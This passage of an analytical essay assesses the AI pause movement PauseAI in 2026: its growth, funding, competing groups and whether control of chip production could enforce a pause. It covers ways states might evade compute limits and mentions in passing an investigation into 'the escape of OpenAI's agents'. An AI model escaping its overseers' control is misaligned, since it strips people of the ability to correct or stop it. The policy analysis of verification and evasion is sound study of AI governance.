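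Fournes's "Crunch Time" appeal followed within days. In it, Fournes wrote that events since Coxon's resignation had "blown the Overton window as wide open as it is likely to get", and urged people in AI safety to drop everything else for the next few days and contact journalists and politicians, preferably through an existing organisation. Fournes also asked Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, suggesting that a Nobel Peace Prize might follow, and asked Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, to announce a summit on such a treaty.

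On 15 September PauseAI's British chapter protested at the gates of Downing Street. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in recent days. Joseph Miller, the chapter's director, remembered its first protest, in 2023, when there were "just the two of us". He described steady growth until the previous week, when Coxon spoke out and "suddenly the message clicks".

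Nearly a thousand people, most of them young, marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November to demand a pause and international rules, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. Mills also put PauseAI's rally at around 1,000, about three times the size of the February march.

Miller credits Coxon with the breakthrough, and the order of events supports this. Da Rui and Fournes had expected something similar. They list researchers walking out of AI companies as an important signal, but count it towards agreement among elites, which they leave mainly to others to build. PauseAI's own job was to be ready for a trigger event. Three years of campaigning may have made the message easier to recognise when an insider repeated it, but nobody can show that it did.

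PauseAI was only partly ready for the surge. While it was under way, Fournes wrote that the group was "capacity constrained" and needed help. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the London rally drew the equivalent of at most one in twenty of the new supporters, and some of the marchers must have been members already. Many of the new supporters presumably lived far from London, and signing up to a campaign takes much less effort than attending a march. Still, the march tripled in size, which is a bigger gain than most groups get from a week of headlines.

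Fournes was probably wrong about the timing. The appeal gave supporters "a matter of days, not weeks or months", but politicians were still taking new positions on AI in late November.

### What the governments did

Neither government did what Fournes had asked. On 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In October he set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails". On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Trump's language had softened, but the policy had changed very little.

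Burnham came closer. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published nine days after the London rally, the prime minister called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. This is a summit process led by a country PauseAI had identified as a likely convener, but the compact does not include a pause. The rally may have encouraged Burnham, but so may the lab leaders, whose support for a slowdown made the subject much safer for any politician to raise.

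Their support also shifted the discussion from a pause to "pacing", a word the companies can define for themselves. In November Amodei proposed mandatory testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but he rejected a general pause. PauseAI planned for hostile politicians or extremists taking over its movement, but it has less protection against an industry that adopts a milder version of its demand. Moderate measures now have powerful backers, so a supporter of the radical flank theory would count Amodei's proposal as a success. But the companies' own employees had asked for pacing in July, so PauseAI was not needed to make the idea look moderate.

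In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) wrote in late November that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia thought AI was advancing dangerously fast, but did not yet consider the issue extremely important. Wiblin also thought politicians especially fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. If so, a warning can influence politicians before many voters care about the issue, which helps a small movement.

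### How little money PauseAI has

Da Rui and Fournes say that everything PauseAI achieved up to mid-2026 cost less than $600,000, or about $200,000 a year. Fournes says that the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024 and that ControlAI's budget is about ten times PauseAI's. Both groups do work that PauseAI does not. The gap with research is wider. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant. That is sixty times what PauseAI spent in three years.

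Other grassroots groups are short of money too. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls them "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety and wants new money to arrive within weeks. Gates adds that the shortage makes groups timid, so they pass up chances they might otherwise take. The organisations in this roundup mostly described themselves, nobody checked their claims, and Gates had founded one of them. The roundup is good evidence that the groups feel short of money, but weaker evidence that they would spend more of it well.

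In mid-2026 PauseAI expected to run out of money in October. Fournes later reported a large donation that would extend its funding by about two months, to roughly December. If the money ran out, PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers. It was still drawing large crowds to street protests in late November, but a group with a few weeks of money left can hardly hire organisers to train tens of thousands of newcomers. It is unclear how many of those newcomers gave money.

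None of this shows that another $100,000 would do much good. Donors look for neglected causes because the first people to work on a problem usually find the easiest gains, but neglect is only a reason to give if there are gains to find. A field may lack money because funders overlooked it, or because they considered it and judged that it would not work. These explanations can be hard to tell apart. When the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, closed in 2025, its defenders blamed both its own hiring mistakes and funders who favour research over advocacy.

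There is little research to settle the question. According to a project proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund such work, "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilise people around AI governance. Da Rui and Fournes argue that willing people are plentiful and that PauseAI lacks the capacity to train them. The best evidence for this is from September, when people arrived faster than PauseAI could use them. But the numbers would look the same if most of them had only wanted to sign something. Funding organisers in only some cities, then comparing how many recruits were still active six months later, would help distinguish the two explanations.

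### A more crowded field

Elmore's 2023 description of the outside game as almost empty no longer fits the United States. Gage counts $44.4 million spent in the 2026 midterms by campaign groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds, at least 74 times what PauseAI has spent since its founding. Most election money buys advertisements, which leave no local groups behind, so grassroots organising can still be neglected when political spending is high.

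Other groups are filling that gap too. Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026 to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 US election. Its ultimate aim is close to PauseAI's: a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Irreplaceable called on Americans to join its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* on 20 October, in partnership with eighteen organisations that include the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and National Nurses United, but not PauseAI. Several of these partners already have the members and experienced organisers that PauseAI has spent three years trying to acquire. Most of the partners are also on the political left, so if they come to dominate the cause, PauseAI's efforts to stay nonpartisan may make little difference.

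Da Rui and Fournes can still say that they know of no other group building a worldwide movement for a pause, because Humans in Control and Irreplaceable both concentrate on the United States. PauseAI may well remain the main organisation of its kind in Europe and Australia. But a donor who cares most about Washington now has several groups to choose from, and some of them already organise in the United States, where PauseAI has no chapter.

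## Whether control of chip production makes a pause enforceable

If a movement persuaded governments to promise a pause, those governments would still have to enforce it. PauseAI expects them to do so by controlling the supply of chips, an idea older than PauseAI. Yglesias (2022), in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, described the fear that regulating AI would mean regulating every AI researcher in the world, and suggested the Dutch manufacturer ASML as a way around that problem.

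### From silicon wafer to AI chip

An AI chip has two main parts, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The logic die does the calculations. High-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory dies, holds the data and supplies it fast enough to keep the logic die busy. Both sit on a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring that connects them.

Production starts with a wafer of very pure silicon. A factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, usually from a Japanese supplier, and a lithography machine projects the pattern of the circuits onto it. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML spent 17 years and $9 billion developing EUV machines, and no other company makes them. The German company Zeiss supplies the mirrors for these machines. TSMC uses the machines in Taiwan to make logic dies for most AI companies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron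 make most of the advanced memory. Nvidia designs chips but has no factories.

PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* puts TSMC's share of modern AI chips at roughly 90%. That still looks about right in 2026, since TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. But PauseAI's claim that Nvidia designs "virtually all" the chips used for training is out of date. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's.

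### If one company stopped

PauseAI claims that if ASML, TSMC or Nvidia paused, "the entire AI industry would pause". This list leaves out the makers of memory chips, which matter at least as much as Nvidia.

| Who stops | What ends at once | What continues | Who could step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Deliveries of EUV machines | Chipmaking on installed machines | Nobody, for EUV |
| TSMC | Most new AI chips outside China | Existing data centres | Samsung, in part; SMIC inside China |
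| SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron together | Most new high-bandwidth memory | Chip assembly, until stocks run out | CXMT of China, two generations behind |
| Nvidia | Sales of the most widely used AI chips | Production of Google's and Amazon's chips | Google, Amazon and AMD; Huawei inside China |

Stopping Nvidia's chip supply alone would not be enough to enforce a pause. Google and Amazon would continue to design their own AI chips, and TSMC could offer them the manufacturing capacity that Nvidia no longer needed. Training would slow down while other companies adapted their software to these chips, and then recover.

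ASML has no substitute, but if it stopped delivering machines, its customers would keep the ones they already own. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips from the past year make up about 70% of the total. If factories merely repeated last year's output with their existing machines, capacity would still grow by about 70% in the next year. Production would fall sooner if ASML also withheld its engineers and spare parts.

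A halt at TSMC comes closest to what PauseAI describes. Samsung could take over some orders, but moving a design to another factory is slow. But AI companies would keep every chip they had, and could keep training new models with about twice the computing power that existed seven months before the halt. Stopping the supply of chips limits growth in computing power, but a pause also needs control over the chips already in data centres.

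### ASML's off switch and the Amsterdam protest

PauseAI writes that ASML's machines have "remote kill-switches", so that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built". The claim goes back to a May 2024 Bloomberg report, in which unnamed people said ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable its machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Even if they were right, disabling the machines would be a crude way to pause AI. The same machines print processors for phones and laptops, so much of the electronics industry would stop too, while AI chips that had already left the factory would keep working.

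At a protest of about 25 people in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025, PauseAI asked the Dutch government to require ASML to supply only customers who met three conditions: committing to a moratorium on superintelligence, accepting checks by an independent commission, and requiring the same of their own business customers. ASML sells its machines to chipmakers, not to AI labs, so the terms would have to pass from ASML to TSMC, then to Nvidia, and then to companies such as OpenAI.

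The Netherlands already requires export licences for EUV machines and uses them to keep the machines out of China, so it has a legal way to set conditions on exports. But there is no moratorium yet for customers to commit to. The Dutch government would have to write one and impose it on companies in Taiwan and the United States, or wait for the treaty that controlling the supply chain was meant to make unnecessary.

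### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), co-written by PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, sets out a more detailed plan. It proposes a worldwide ban on training runs above a set number of operations, a threshold that an expert panel would lower as algorithms improved. The plan would combine technical limits on chips, tracing of chips and legal limits on who can make or buy them.

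Offline licensing is the technical limit closest to a pause button. Each chip is licensed for a set number of operations, which are counted by its firmware, the low-level software that runs it. When the chip reaches that number, it slows down or shuts off until its owner gets a new licence from a regulator. To start a pause, the regulator stops issuing licences. This would work even on chips with no internet connection, and Intel already sells processors with features that it can activate later in a similar way.

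Each chip would be traced from the factory, where it would get an identity number in a global registry. Owners would report sales and transfers, and cloud companies would check who was renting large amounts of computing power and why. The legal limits would be export controls and production quotas, much like the quotas the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled medicines.

Inspectors would look for violations by comparing records that different parties keep. A factory's output should match the registry, customs papers and the number of chips in data centres. Secure chips could also issue "receipts" for their calculations, which inspectors could add up to see how much computation had gone into a model. If one country suspected another, it could request a surprise inspection, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can.

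Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Firmware licences could be ready within a year, but a well-resourced government might tamper with or forge them. Tamper-proof hardware would be much harder to defeat, but it needs several years of research, and chips sold in the meantime would need retrofitting. A developer could also split a large training run into pieces that each stay under the limit. One proposed defence, restricting the connections between chips, is already becoming less effective, because Google DeepMind has shown that training can work across distant sites with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need.

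### Finding a hidden data centre

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that electricity use would reveal where a country was hiding AI chips in violation of a pause. Each chip uses about as much power as an average American home. A bunker with its own diesel generators would avoid conspicuous power lines, but powering 200,000 chips would take about twenty tanker trucks of fuel a day.

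Epoch AI has shown on a small scale how outsiders can estimate a site's computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the rooftop cooling units to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use. Blurred fan blades and what looked like water vapour suggested which buildings were running. From this and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of measurement.

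The range of uncertainty was 36,000 to 141,000. That is precise enough to identify a large data centre worth inspecting, but not to enforce a numerical limit. Satellites also cannot show whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Inspectors would have to go inside to find out, which requires the host government's permission.

### How far China could go alone

Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China is even further behind in chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

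A shortage of memory is the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could make tens of millions of logic dies a year for Huawei if it used its advanced lines for nothing else. But according to Epoch AI, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. This is the best evidence for PauseAI's premise, because it shows that export controls can hold back a large and determined country for years. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei had put off selling AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, so companies elsewhere could not easily turn to it during a pause.

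Some foreign parts also get past the controls. When analysts took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. Huawei has also designed a chip around a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity.

The US government could undo much of the advantage by itself. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028.

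Even 7% of the largest data centre is a lot of computing power. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieved 30% of that speed, Horinger would perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. Until recently, many people thought training a frontier model took at least that many.

### Less compute every year

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, presents data on how the company's models had improved. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. California and New York use 10^26 as the threshold in their frontier AI laws, and a pause with the same threshold would have allowed most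 of those models.

Better algorithms make any fixed threshold weaker over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. A run that needs 100,000 chips now would need fewer than 500 of the same chips after three years. They would use about as much electricity as 500 American homes, and satellites would not pick out a site that small.

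Supporters of a ban reply that it would slow research on algorithms too. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the necessary skills, and predicts that most of them would stop if governments outlawed the work. Kaplan's statement partly supports this reply, since he also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need it for experiments, so a freeze on chips would make new algorithms harder to find. If a pause cut the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from sixfold to twofold, then after three years the same capability would take 1.25 × 10^25 operations, or 12,500 chips, which would still fill a conspicuous building.

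Nobody knows how large the slowdown would be, and it would shrink if AI systems took over the research. PauseAI accepts in *Implementing a Pause internationally* that regulation would have to tighten over time and that governments might eventually have to stop hardware from improving. Control of chips could plausibly sustain a pause for several years, but PauseAI wants a pause with no end date, which would require increasingly intrusive control of ever smaller computers.

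Instead of relying only on counts of operations, regulators could base limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested this approach. Kaplan objects that this measure misses what models learn later. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored better on loss than its o3 model but was less capable overall, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3. Regulators could avoid this problem by testing finished models, but the training that a pause was meant to prevent would already have happened.

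### Who would have to stop

PauseAI's texts differ on how many countries a pause needs. PauseAI has said that an American or even a Californian ban would be enough, but it writes in *Building the Pause Button* that it does "not expect any single country to be able to implement a Pause". Da Rui and Fournes rule out asking for a unilateral pause.

The first two positions are compatible if PauseAI means that an American ban would work but the United States would never adopt one alone. The third is harder to reconcile with them. Da Rui and Fournes write that a pause works only if developers cannot train their systems outside the treaty's jurisdiction, and a Californian ban would not stop them from doing so. Fournes added a further complication in September 2026 by writing that every government could "act within their own borders" while pressing Washington to join.

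PauseAI could reconcile most of this by treating a national ban as a first step. *The Feasibility of a Pause* already allows for China to join a treaty "somewhat later". How much later depends on how long China would need to catch up, and the Horinger calculation suggests that a chip shortage would not hold it back for long if it had the best algorithms. Competition also leaves some room for a company to show restraint alone. According to 机器之心, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, though this is far short of a pause.

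### What the treaties show

All of these enforcement methods depend on governments agreeing to use them. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not take political will for granted. PauseAI cites past treaties as evidence that agreement is possible, but the treaties differ in what they show.

The Montreal Protocol on CFCs is the most encouraging precedent. All 197 countries concerned joined, and by PauseAI's figures emissions of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by more than 99% since 1986. Enforcement was easier because only a small number of companies made CFCs, as a small number now make AI chips. But the CFC makers could also sell replacements, so the ban cost them relatively little. PauseAI would let AI companies keep working on medical research and climate modelling, but few investors would consider that a replacement for the most capable general-purpose models.

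The Biological Weapons Convention shows that countries can agree to a ban they cannot enforce. It has 185 member states but no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. A pause on AI would probably be easier to police, at least while training takes large data centres, because those are much harder to hide than a weapons laboratory.

Human cloning is weaker evidence of either kind. The 2005 United Nations declaration on cloning is not binding, although PauseAI counts about 60 countries with full or partial bans and no verified case of a cloned human. Few governments or companies wanted to clone people, so the bans required little sacrifice.

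Al Ramiah and colleagues rely most on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Its inspectors uncovered undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran, so verification can work even when a government is hiding something. But North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. The treaty also let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas under a pause the leading AI powers would have to stop first. That might be easier for China than for the United States if Chan (2026) is right, in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI.

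A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. They were rivals, and both already had the weapons. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating.
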